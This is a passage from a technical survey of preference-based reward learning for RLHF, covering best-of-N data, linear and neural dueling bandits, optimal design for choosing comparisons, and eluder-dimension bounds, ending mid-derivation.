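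Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets, using fixed embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP contains preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The team tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, using an existing reward model to label the better response. The table gives averages over five runs.

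| Training data | Margin of the learned reward | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.000085 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gives better accuracy than the two safety data sets, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin and the best accuracy, so neither margin nor connectivity alone explains the accuracy ranking. Even together, they do not explain why PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF, which has a larger margin and higher connectivity, although this difference is little more than its standard error.

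Four data sets are too few to easily separate the effect of connectivity from other differences in content. The estimates of ρ are also doubtful in absolute terms. ρ is 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback's own training pairs is 0.0009, probably because 10,000 pairs are too few to estimate the smallest eigenvalue reliably for an embedding with thousands of dimensions. The margins come from the learned rewards, so they partly reflect how easily the model could fit the training votes.

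### Best-of-N data

Developers often make preference data by sampling N responses to a prompt, having a person or a model pick the best, and pairing it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. Pukdee and colleagues study this method, starting with a simpler version in which the rejected response is an independent sample from the same language model.

In this version the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, even though the judge always picks the truly best response. The fitted reward is the logarithm of a response's probability of being the chosen one divided by its probability of being sampled. Let F be the fraction of sampled responses that are no better than the given one. When every single response is improbable, the fitted reward is close to

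(N − 1) · log F + constant.

This reward preserves the true order, but its size depends on N and on what else the language model tends to produce. The margin between the 90th-percentile response and the median response is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. The choice of N affects later training because a fixed KL penalty restrains the policy less when margins are larger. With β = 1, penalised training would ideally produce the best-of-N distribution.

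In the practical versions, the chosen response always beats the rejected one, so the fitted margins are again infinite if the rewards have no limit. If the rewards are bounded, the class is convex, and the rejected response is random, the mean squared difference in margins from the simpler version is at most of order 1/(N − 1). If the rejected response is instead the worst one, the difference from a similar reference version shrinks exponentially.

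Pukdee and colleagues find that margins grow linearly with N, while connectivity shrinks exponentially because large N leaves few comparisons between middling responses. For example, if each pair consists of the best and worst of N responses, 36% of pairs include a response from the middle fifth of the quality range when N = 2, but only about one pair in 1,800 does when N = 16.

The exponential decline is less certain when the rejected response is random. The theorem for independent rejected responses gives a lower bound on connectivity that shrinks exponentially, but its upper bound includes a term that does not depend on N. Suppose there are 100 equally likely responses with per-option values. As N grows, the best response is nearly always chosen, and it is compared with each of the others equally often. The comparison graph becomes a star, so ρ approaches 0.5 instead of zero.

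In the accuracy bound, the estimation error is proportional to 1/(N²ρ), so a larger N helps only while ρ falls more slowly than 1/N². The bound treats the remaining factors as independent of N, but the range of the target reward grows linearly with N, and a class that contains this reward must have an exponentially small curvature constant. The formula may therefore understate the error when N is large.

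On artificial data, large N gave better accuracy when there were few comparisons. With 8,192 or more, N = 2 was at least as good, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. Responses from a Llama model to UltraFeedback prompts showed only part of this pattern. With a random rejected response, 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2. The set of 8,192 needed half as many generated responses, but small N never overtook large N. These experiments measured accuracy on test pairs and did not train a policy on the scores, so they do not directly address over-optimisation.

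Changing which responses the language model produces can also widen particular margins. According to the formula for the fitted reward, the margin between two responses grows when more sampled responses fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 by making responses in certain score ranges more or less common. For PKU-SafeRLHF, more low-scoring responses improved accuracy and more high-scoring ones reduced it, as they expected for a task that separates harmful answers from acceptable ones. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy improved when medium-scoring responses became rarer. Their explanation is that most of the original responses already scored about as well as the correct answers in the test pairs.

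## Choosing comparisons during learning when rewards are linear

The comparisons in a fixed data set may leave some important reward differences unmeasured. A learner that picks its own pairs can calculate which differences are still uncertain and request votes on those.

### One round of a linear dueling bandit

In a linear contextual dueling bandit, the K options in each round have known feature vectors, and the same parameter vector θ* determines their rewards in every round. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) analyses an algorithm for this problem called Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP). MaxInP starts with t₀ random comparisons, enough for their feature differences to cover every direction.

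After that, each round begins by fitting θ̂ to all past votes with the logistic loss. The learner also keeps the matrix V = Σ x_i x_iᵀ, where x_i is the feature difference in comparison i. This is the covariance matrix S multiplied by the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true parameter always lies in the confidence ellipsoid

(θ* − θ̂)ᵀV(θ* − θ̂) ≤ η², where η = (1/(2γ)) √((d/2) log(1 + 2T/d) + log(1/δ)).

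The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with many votes. For example, after 100 votes on pairs with feature difference (1, 0) and four on pairs with (0, 1), it extends η/10 from θ̂ in the first direction and η/2 in the second.

For a pair with feature difference u, let w(u) = √(uᵀV⁻¹u). As in the coverage bound, the error in the pair's estimated reward difference is at most ηw(u). An option is promising if no other option's estimated reward exceeds its own by more than this bound. MaxInP compares the pair of promising options with the largest w, observes the vote and updates V with the pair's feature difference.

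### Why one vote informs many pairs

A vote on a pair with feature difference x lowers w(u)² for every other pair by

(uᵀV⁻¹x)² / (1 + w(x)²).

This is zero only if uᵀV⁻¹x = 0. For example, the earlier options a, b and c have feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.1), and V is the identity matrix. A vote between a and b reduces w² for that pair from 2 to 0.67. It also reduces w² for b and c by almost the same percentage, from 1.45 to 0.49, although c was not in the vote. With one-hot features, w² for b and c would fall only from 2 to 1.67, and w² for two options outside the vote would not change.

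Adding up these reductions gives the regret bound. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, the best option is always promising. Any other promising option has an estimated reward at most ηw below the best option's, and the error in this estimated difference is at most ηw. MaxInP compares the promising pair with the largest w, so its average regret in round t is at most 2ηw_t, where w_t is the chosen pair's w.

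The values of w_t cannot stay large. Each vote multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + w_t², but the determinant of a d × d matrix built from T bounded vectors is at most of order (T/d)^d. The sum of the w_t² is therefore of order d log T, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the sum of the w_t is at most of order √(dT log T). Since η is of order √(d log T)/γ, total regret is of order

(d/γ) √T log T.

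The number of options, K, does not appear in the bound because the proof uses the number of directions in feature space, d, instead. With one-hot features, however, d = K, and the bound is worse than the √(KT) bound for K-armed dueling bandits. Ignoring constants, it is better only when K > d², which means more than 100 options for 10 features.

Saha and Gopalan also give an algorithm that eliminates options in stages and has regret of order √(dT log K). They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT). *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) shows that this lower bound also holds for weak regret, which counts only the better of the two chosen options. If every feature can be as large as 1, so that feature vectors can have length √d, the lower bound rises to order d√T.

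The constants in the MaxInP bound are large. With 10 features, feature and parameter vectors of length at most 1, and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 18 million rounds.

### Other ways to select the pair

Among promising options, MaxInP does not favor those with higher estimated rewards. CoLSTIM, an algorithm by Bengs and colleagues, adds random noise to each estimated reward, with more noise for more uncertain options, and picks the option with the highest total. The opponent is the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first. In simulations with 50 options and 10 features, CoLSTIM had the lowest regret, while MaxInP was only slightly better than picking pairs at random. Two methods that estimate a separate value for each option did about as badly as random choice, as expected, because the feature vectors changed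 every round. CoLSTIM also took about 7 seconds to select its pairs, compared with about 160 seconds for MaxInP, which must examine every pair of promising options.

Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose choosing both options together by maximising

θ̂ · (φ(a) + φ(b)) + βw(φ(a) − φ(b)),

where β sets the weight on exploration. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the same idea for general reward functions. In their simulation with 30 options and 10 features, it gave lower regret over 2,000 rounds than MaxInP and CoLSTIM. They attribute this to the older methods' exploration bonuses, which grow with 1/γ and so lead to too much exploration.

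### When predictable votes help

If a beats b with probability p, the variance of one vote is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a pair with a 99% favourite. Di and colleagues prove a regret bound that depends on the variances σ_t² of the votes:

regret of order (d/γ) √(Σ σ_t²) + d/γ², ignoring logarithms.

If every comparison has a 99% favourite, the main term is about five times smaller than for even pairs with the same γ.

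This advantage is limited under the Bradley-Terry model, where the variance of a vote equals the slope of the logistic function at that pair and so is never smaller than γ. The main term of the variance-aware bound is therefore at least d√(T/γ), which is at least 2d√T. The bound of Ben Yahmed and colleagues has a main term of order d√T with no factor of γ, so the variance-aware bound is no better over a long enough run. Di and colleagues point out that perfectly predictable votes would reduce regret to order d, but such votes cannot occur under the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards.

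Low variance can help more with other functions linking rewards to votes. If the win probability rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the reward difference goes from −1 to 1, the slope is always 1/2, but the variance falls to zero at the ends. Even then, a learner with low average regret mostly compares nearly equal options, whose votes have a variance close to 1/4. A variance-aware bound is useful only because the proof can ignore rounds in which the learner exploits what it already knows, and only if the votes in the exploratory rounds are predictable.

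Di and colleagues also ran simulations in which they multiplied θ* by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Larger multiples made the votes more predictable, and their algorithm's regret fell. Their regret bound, however, rises with the multiple, because under the Bradley-Terry model 1/γ grows faster than the standard deviation of the votes shrinks. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) proves a variance-aware bound for neural rewards.

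### Optimal design for a fixed number of labels

When labelers judge pairs before anyone uses the reward model, comparing two bad responses does no more harm than comparing two good ones. The learner therefore only needs to divide a fixed number of labels among pairs so that the fitted rewards are accurate, and does not need to minimise regret while collecting votes.

Optimal experimental design chooses the share π(x) of votes for each candidate feature difference x. The shares determine the matrix S = Σ π(x) x xᵀ. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of S, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of xᵀS⁻¹x among the candidates, which limits the error on the worst-measured pair. The two criteria select the same designs, for which the largest value of xᵀS⁻¹x is exactly d. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*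 (2025) summarises this result, the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem of 1960.

No design can make the largest value of xᵀS⁻¹x smaller than d, because its average over the votes is always the trace of S⁻¹S, which is d. An optimal design attains this bound, so the coverage factor √(xᵀS⁻¹x) is at most √d for every candidate pair, however many candidates there are.

Suppose there are two features and 1,000 candidate pairs. The responses differ by (1, 0) in 999 of the pairs and by (0, 1) in the last one. Uniform sampling gives each pair the same chance of being labeled. The optimal design gives half the votes to the 999 pairs together and half to the last pair. The table assumes 20,000 votes and nearly equal rewards, so that every logistic slope is about 1/4.

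| | Uniform sampling | Optimal design |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the rare pair | 20 | 10,000 |
| Largest value of xᵀS⁻¹x | 1,000 | 2 |
| Standard error, first coefficient | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Standard error, second coefficient | 0.45 | 0.020 |

Uniform sampling would need about 10 million votes to estimate the second coefficient as accurately as the design does. Yet both methods have the same mean squared error over all 1,000 pairs, 0.0004. In general, when the slopes are equal, the optimal design's average error is no larger than uniform sampling's, because xᵀS⁻¹x is at most d for every pair under the design and exactly d on average under uniform sampling. If only the average matters, giving 3% of the votes to the rare pair nearly halves the mean squared error compared with either method.

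### Applying design to preference data

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single pairs to lists of responses that a person ranks together. Their method, Dope, represents each list as a matrix whose columns are the feature differences between its responses. For direct ratings, they show that the squared error summed over any list is at most of order d²/n after n queries, ignoring logarithms. They also construct an example with L lists in which the same argument gives a weaker bound, of order dL/n, for uniform sampling. In their experiments on question-answering data, Dope gave fewer ranking errors than the baselines.

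The optimal shares depend only on the features, so one can compute them before collecting any votes. The optimisation is convex, but the number of candidate subsets can be very large, such as 3.9 million when choosing four responses from 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) reduces the computation by examining only a random sample of these subsets at each step.

An optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different pairs or lists. This limit does not depend on the number of candidates, but it is still large for language-model embeddings, at about 8.4 million when d = 4,096 features. A theorem in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) requires at least d² samples, which would be about 16.8 million, or 105 times the size of HH-RLHF.

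With fewer labels, one can greedily choose the pair that most increases the determinant of V. Adding a pair with feature difference x multiplies the determinant by 1 + w(x)², so the best choice is always the pair with the largest w. MaxInP uses the same rule but applies it only to promising options instead of all candidates.

These designs do not account for the logistic slope. In the earlier example of a single feature with values from 0 to 10, the design puts every vote on the two extreme options because their feature difference is largest. But votes on such an unequal pair carry little information. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* avoids this problem by assuming that reward differences never exceed 2, where the slope is still above 0.1. With a wider range, the learner has to estimate θ* from early votes and use that estimate to decide which pairs are informative.

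A design also relies on the reward being linear. It may assign most votes to pairs with very unusual features, which could be garbled responses. If the reward of such responses does not follow the same linear formula, these votes will distort the estimates for ordinary responses.

### When uniform sampling fails

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) state in the abstract of *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts uniformly at random leads to a constant loss. Their theorem makes the narrower claim that, for some number of labels T and some set of prompts, a learner that samples prompts uniformly and then picks the response with the highest fitted reward has a constant loss with high probability.

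The proof uses N prompts, far more than the number of labels, with two responses each. On all but one prompt, the feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0). On the remaining prompt it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameter vector is

θ* = α(1/2, √3/2), with α = 2 log(N − 1),

so the better response leads by α/2 on every prompt. With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, the learner never samples the unusual prompt and the better response wins every vote. The fitted parameter vector is then (α, 0), which ranks the two responses to the unusual prompt in the wrong order.

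For a million prompts and 10,000 labels, this happens with probability at least 98%, and the learner loses 13.8 on that prompt. Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt, but the average loss over all prompts is only 0.000014. The reward difference must also grow with log N for the votes to be almost certain to agree. The result does not show that the loss persists as T increases for a fixed set of prompts, since uniform sampling would eventually reach the unusual one.

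Das and colleagues propose Active Preference Optimization (APO), which always requests a vote on the prompt and pair with the largest uncertainty. It gives more weight to past votes on pairs with a steep logistic slope. They prove that its loss on the worst prompt is of order d/√(γT), ignoring logarithms and some factors that depend on the length of θ*. This guarantee is uninformative in the example above, because the full bound is about 2.7 million with its unspecified constants set to 1, while the loss cannot exceed 13.8. The method should still work well there. One vote on an ordinary prompt and one on the unusual prompt would almost certainly both favour the better response, and fitting them would then recover θ* exactly if we limit the estimate's length to α.

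### Label savings in experiments

Das and colleagues simplified APO for their experiments. The simplified version picks pairs in batches by their values of w, without weighting past votes by the slope. Since w does not depend on the votes, all the pairs could be chosen in advance, as in an optimal design. This version updates V only after each batch, so a batch may contain many pairs that measure nearly the same direction. Updating V after each selection would avoid this without any extra labels.

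They first trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a pool of 5,000 candidate comparisons and a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 250 comparisons chosen by APO (5% of the pool) than on 2,000 chosen at random (40%). They then trained two language models, one on the scores of a reward model that used 10% of the pool, chosen by APO, and the other on the scores of a reward model that used 40%, chosen at random. The first language model won 60% of the head-to-head comparisons.

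An eightfold saving may be hard to reproduce with human labelers. The classifier always preferred the more positive text, so the labels contained no random errors. Sentiment may also be unusually simple to learn, since a single direction in GPT-2's features could account for much of it.

Das and colleagues also tested APO on HH-RLHF prompts with Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using an existing reward model to judge the responses. APO was again more accurate than random selection with the same number of labels, and with 2,000 labels the resulting language model won 60% of comparisons. However, they built the candidate set so that 56% of the pairs had small reward differences, to make careful selection more important. They do not report how many labels APO saved in this experiment.

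*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten papers from 2023 to 2025 on collecting preferences through active selection, and describes a method that combines D-optimal design with a model of each labeler's expertise.

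## Nonlinear rewards and the cost of finding the best option

With linear rewards, a vote on one pair usually gives some evidence about every other pair. A nonlinear reward can be flat over nearly all options and high on a few, so that votes on the flat part give little evidence about where the good options are. Theorists often measure this difficulty with the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013.

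### The eluder dimension

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use the following version of the definition. Fix the true reward function f* and an accuracy ε. Consider a sequence of options x₁, …, x_m such that, for each i, some function f_i in the reward class satisfies

|f_i(x_i) − f*(x_i)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (f_i(x_j) − f*(x_j))² ≤ ε².

In other words, f_i nearly agrees with f* on all the earlier options but is wrong about the next one. The eluder dimension d_E is the length of the longest such sequence over all choices of f* and all accuracies of ε or coarser. For comparisons, each x is a pair of options and f(x) is the difference between their rewards.

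An optimistic algorithm keeps every reward function whose squared error on past data is within β of the best fit's, and picks the option with the highest reward predicted by any of them. If the true function is among those kept, the regret in a round is at most the largest difference between any two kept functions' predicted rewards for the chosen option.

The eluder dimension limits how often this disagreement can exceed ε. Call an option surprising if it does, and put each surprising option into the first group whose members do not already settle its reward to within ε. No group can have more than d_E members, because each member is a surprise given the earlier ones. There are also at most about β/ε² groups, because a function that is still wrong about a new option must have accumulated a squared error of at least ε² on every group that should have settled it. Surprising rounds therefore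 number at most about d_E · β/ε². Adding up the disagreements gives a regret of order

√(d_E T log M),

where T is the number of rounds and M is the number of functions in the class, or the number needed to approximate all of them closely if the class is infinite.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a version for dueling bandits with any class of bounded rewards. Ignoring logarithms of T, their regret bound is of order

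√(d_E T log M) + (d_E²/γ) log M,

where γ is the curvature constant. Their d_E measures past disagreement by the logistic loss and multiplies the squared error on the new pair by the logistic slope there. For linear rewards, d_E and log M are both of order d, which gives the d√T + d³/γ of the previous sections. They leave open how to compute the algorithm's choices efficiently for general classes.

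Other recent theorems about preferences also rely on the eluder dimension. *OPRIDE* (2026) assumes that it is finite for the class of differences in return, where return is the total reward of a sequence of actions. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states its general bounds in terms of eluder dimensions and covering numbers. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses an eluder dimension in its proof of regret of order log T. How strong these guarantees are for neural rewards depends on how large the dimension is.

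### Small for linear rewards, and for some others

If θ has length at most R and feature vectors have length at most 1, the eluder dimension of linear rewards is of order d log(R/ε). Li and colleagues show a lower bound of the same order. With d = 20, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, the dimension is about 60, ignoring constant factors.

A nonlinear class of reward functions can have a small eluder dimension. Suppose each option is a string of d bits, and its reward is 1 if the number of ones in an unknown subset of the bits is even and −1 if it is odd. Li and colleagues prove that this class has an eluder dimension of at most d. Yet representing the class as an increasing function of a linear score takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, which is 1,023 for 20 bits.

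### A single ReLU neuron

Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, study a reward function that is barely nonlinear. Options are vectors x of length 1 with d entries, θ is an unknown vector of length 1, and

r(x) = max(θ · x − (1 − ε), 0).

This reward function is a neural network with one ReLU unit. It is zero except on a small cap of the sphere around θ, where it rises to ε. A learner that tries an option and sees zero reward can rule out only the directions θ whose caps contain that option.

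For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the cap covers about one part in 72 million of the sphere, so each query that returns zero rules out at most that share of the possible directions. If θ is equally likely to point in any direction, a learner needs at least about 36 million queries for an even chance of finding the cap, even without noise in the rewards. Once a query lands inside the cap, about 20 nearby queries determine θ, because the reward is linear there.

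The same construction gives a lower bound on the eluder dimension. It uses a set of directions far enough apart that none lies in another's cap, and a true reward that is zero everywhere. For each direction u in the set, the neuron pointing at u equals the true reward at all the other directions but differs from it by ε at u, so the whole set is an eluder sequence. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R bounds the length of the weight vector including the offset. For d = 20, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 9.8 million, compared with about 60 for linear rewards.

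Dong and colleagues state larger bounds, with a sample complexity of order ε^(−(d−2)) and an eluder dimension of order ε^(−(d−1)). With ε = 0.1 and d = 20, the first is 10^18 before constants. The exponents appear to be about twice what the proof supports. The proof uses directions ε apart and assumes that no option lies in two caps. But each cap has radius √(2ε), or about 0.45 here, so neighbouring caps overlap. If the directions are far enough apart to prevent overlap, the argument gives an exponent of about (d − 1)/2. Random search finds the cap with the same order of queries, so the larger rate cannot hold for this construction when d is above 3.

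The correction does not change the main conclusion, since the growth is still exponential in d. The table assumes ε = 0.1 and rewards observed without noise.

| Inputs d | Queries that determine a linear reward | Fewest queries for an even chance of finding the ReLU cap | ε^(−(d−2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 69 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 6,250 | 10^8 |
| 20 | 20 | 36 million | 10^18 |
| 50 | 50 | 4 × 10^18 | 10^48 |

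Comparisons make the search harder. In a duel between two options outside the cap, each wins with probability 1/2, and the best option beats one outside the cap only 52.5% of the time. A standard information bound implies that a learner needs about 14 billion duels for a 50% chance of success when d = 20.

However, a learner that never finds the cap loses only 0.1 per round. A taller peak of the same width requires larger weights. For example, raising the best option's advantage from 0.1 to 1 requires weights ten times as large.

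The difficulty depends on the ReLU's flat region. If we replace the ReLU with a strictly increasing function of θ · x, every query gives some information about θ, and Dong and colleagues note that a polynomial number of queries is then enough. A single leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, is one such function. But two leaky ReLUs can reproduce an ordinary ReLU, so the difficulty returns in two-layer networks.

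Optimism can also make an easy problem hard. Dong and colleagues consider a linear true reward and a learner that allows for any two-layer network of width d. They prove that the usual optimistic algorithm needs exponentially many queries, because it keeps trying actions where the reward might have an undiscovered peak. A learner that knew the reward was linear would need d queries.

A problem can have a large eluder dimension and still be easy. If all the functions in a class have the same best option but disagree about poor ones, the eluder dimension can be huge even though the learner already knows which option is best. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes the dissimilarity dimension, which accounts for this. It counts only candidates that would each be good if they were the target and are about equally poor when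 another of them is the target. Up to the details of the definitions, it is never larger than the eluder dimension, and it can be far smaller. For the ReLU caps it remains exponential, because each neuron's peak earns no reward under any other neuron in the set.

### Predicting well without finding the best option

Predicting a reward of zero for every option requires no data and, when d = 20, is wrong on only one random option in 72 million. The mean squared error is about 2.5 × 10^(−12), because the reward is close to zero in most of the cap. A test on 10,000 random comparisons would hardly ever reveal the mistake, because the chance that any of the 20,000 options compared lies in the cap is about 0.03%.

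Predicting the output of a ReLU neuron that is active on much of the sphere also takes fairly few observations. Standard bounds for neurons with bounded weights give an excess squared error of order 1/√n from n observations, regardless of the input dimension. An error of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 observations, ignoring constant factors.

Good prediction is possible even if an opponent chooses the options one at a time. The relevant measure is the sequential Rademacher complexity, which is how well functions in the class can match random signs on adaptively chosen options. Dong and colleagues show that for two-layer networks this complexity grows only polynomially with the dimension and the size of the weights, while the eluder dimension grows exponentially.

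A predictor can be accurate on every option the learner chooses and still underestimate the best one. If the learner always chooses the option with the highest prediction, it may never try the best option. The data then never contradict the low estimate, and the learner can keep choosing a worse option indefinitely.

### Few options in each round

If only K options are available in each round, the learner can afford to try all of them occasionally. *Beyond UCB* (2020), by Foster and Rakhlin, uses this to reduce bandits to regression. Their algorithm, SquareCB, takes any method that predicts rewards online and turns the predictions into choice probabilities. An option whose predicted reward is g below the highest gets probability

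1/(K + λg),

where λ controls exploration, and the option with the highest prediction gets the remaining probability. With λ = 100 and predicted rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities are 89%, 7%, 2% and 1%.

If the true reward belongs to a class of M functions, the regret over T rounds with K options per round is of order √(KT log M), which does not depend on the eluder dimension. For a single ReLU neuron with 20 inputs, log M is about 20 log T, so with 16 options per round and a million rounds the bound is about 66,000 before constants, or 0.07 per round. With 72 million options per round, the bound would be far larger than a million, which is the maximum possible regret if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

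SquareCB does not find the cap in the earlier example any faster. Its regret is measured against the best of the K options offered, and if these are 16 random directions, all of them almost certainly have a reward of zero. For a language model that samples 16 responses per prompt, the guarantee compares the chosen response only with those 16, not with a much better response that the model never writes. Foster and Rakhlin also cover continuous sets of options with linear structure, where the dimension of the option space replaces K.

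*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the approach to comparisons. In each round, its algorithm, AURORA, lists the options that are best under some preference function still consistent with the votes. If there is only one, it picks that option without requesting a vote. Otherwise it requests a vote on two options from the list. It draws them uniformly at first, and switches to a rule like SquareCB's if the accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold.

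Let Δ be the smallest lead of the best option over any other, over all prompts. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on K, the regret is at most of order

min(√T, d_E/Δ),

and the number of votes is at most of order min(T, d_E²/Δ²). With a million rounds, Δ = 0.1 and an eluder dimension of 60, the regret bound is 600 and the algorithm requests at most 360,000 votes. If the eluder dimension is 9.8 million, the regret bound rises only to 1,000, but the limit on votes becomes a million, so there may be no saving in labels.

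The theorem assumes a fixed number of options per round, a preference function in the class, and transitive preferences. Sekhari and colleagues also cap the differences between options at 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this keeps the logistic slope above 0.19, so the bounds avoid the very small curvature constants discussed earlier.

### Settling for a local maximum

Dong and colleagues propose local regret as a weaker goal for continuous options. It compares the learner's reward with that of the worst approximate local maximum instead of the best option overall. An approximate local maximum is an option where the reward has almost no slope and does not curve upwards much in any direction.

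The ViOlin algorithm fits a model that predicts the reward, its gradient and its curvature, and picks the option with the highest predicted reward. If the previous option was on a slope, an accurate model predicts a higher reward nearby, so the next choice is better. To measure slopes, it queries options a tiny distance apart and divides the difference in reward by the distance.

For two-layer networks, the local regret is of order T^(3/4)/ε², where ε is the tolerance on the slope, and depends on the number of inputs only through logarithms. Reaching an approximate local maximum takes about ε^(−8) rounds times a factor for the complexity of the class, or at least 100 million rounds for ε = 0.1. The result becomes an ordinary regret bound when every local maximum is also global, as with linear rewards, strictly increasing functions of them, and networks whose output is concave in the option.

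The guarantee is vacuous for the ReLU neuron because every option on the flat part has zero slope and zero curvature, and so counts as a local maximum. A learner that stays there has no local regret.

It is also unclear how to run ViOlin on votes, because the algorithm requires noiseless rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a duel between two almost identical options is nearly a coin toss, so measuring slopes would take an enormous number of votes. Dong and colleagues prove that noise is a problem even when rewards are observed directly. In their example, reaching a local maximum takes a number of observations proportional to the number of inputs, even though the class contains only as many reward functions as there are inputs.

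### Localised eluder dimensions

Logistic models have a related but milder problem. For an increasing function of a linear score, Li and colleagues give an upper bound on the eluder dimension that includes the square of the ratio between the function's steepest and flattest slopes. When a logistic model converts reward differences of up to 10 into win probabilities, this factor is about 30 million.

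Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that some exponential dependence is unavoidable if one uses the ordinary definition with the logistic loss. Let S be the largest absolute value of the linear score. Their lower bound for d features contains the factor

exp(min(⌊S⌋, d − 1)/4300).

This establishes how the dimension grows in the limit, but the factor reaches 2 only when S and d are both near 3,000. For S = 5 and d = 768, the whole bound is about 38, so it does not show that a logistic model with a moderate reward range has a large eluder dimension.

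The localised eluder dimension counts only sequences at small scales, where the remaining errors are already small. For logistic models, Bakhtiari and colleagues bound it by d times a logarithm. This moves the exponential factor to a separate regret term that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A learner can lose at most 1 per round, but that term still includes 12e^S, which is about 264,000 for S = 10. Their bandit theorem assumes the learner observes a cost for one option at a time, so it does not directly cover duels.

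Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that in the 2025 version of this work, the regret before localisation can grow linearly with T. Bakhtiari and colleagues have since corrected a definition and several proofs, and they thank Abeille, one of Ben Yahmed's co-authors, for pointing out a serious error. The corrected version has a sublinear regret bound.

Neither refinement removes the difficulty with the ReLU neuron. At smaller scales the caps can be lower and therefore narrower, so more of them fit on the sphere and the sequences become longer. The theorem of Ben Yahmed and colleagues also covers this class, but the class's d_E is exponential. In a simulation with a cosine reward and 30 options, their algorithm had lower regret over 2,000 rounds than two earlier neural-network methods. A learner can try each of 30 options many times, so the simulation does not test search in a large space.

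### Which hard cases resemble preference data

Some tasks have rewards like the ReLU neuron's. If a mathematics problem has a single correct answer and labelers consider all wrong answers equally bad, votes between wrong answers do not help find the right one. The difficulty of the search then depends on how often the language model writes a correct response. If 1% of its responses are correct, 69 samples have an even chance of including one. If only one in 72 million is correct, the search is as hard as in the ReLU example, and a better rule for choosing comparisons would hardly help.

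The flat region is less plausible for most writing tasks. Labelers can usually tell which of two answers is less wrong or which of two explanations is clearer, and their votes point towards better responses. The uniform distribution over directions is also a worst-case choice. A pretrained model mostly produces fluent and relevant text, which may occupy a small part of the embedding space, and the learner often chooses among only a few sampled responses.

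The failure of optimism concerns an algorithm that developers rarely use. Reward-model training fits one function to the votes and does not search for the most favourable function still consistent with them. Dong and colleagues remark that optimism has not proved useful in empirical work on deep reinforcement learning either.

Narrow peaks are more worrying when they are errors in a fitted reward model than when they are good responses that nobody has found. Human votes almost never cover a falsely high peak. Training a language model against the scores can still find one, as in the earlier example of over-optimisation, because it can evaluate the reward model millions of times without new votes.

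## Neural bandit algorithms and the wide-network approximation

The single ReLU neuron in the previous section shows that finding the best option under a neural reward can take exponentially many queries. Several neural bandit algorithms still have regret bounds that, under certain conditions, grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Their proofs require a network so wide that training hardly changes its weights, which makes it behave like a linear model with fixed features.

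### A wide network as a linear model

Let f(x; θ) be the network's score for option x, θ the vector of all its weights, and θ₀ the random weights at the start of training. If θ stays close to θ₀, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ₀. The right-hand side is linear in θ. The gradient takes the place of the feature vector φ(x), with one entry for each weight. The algorithms below initialise the network so that its two halves cancel, which makes f(x; θ₀) zero for every option.

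A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why width makes this approximation accurate. Suppose

f(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σ v_j max(w_j · x, 0),

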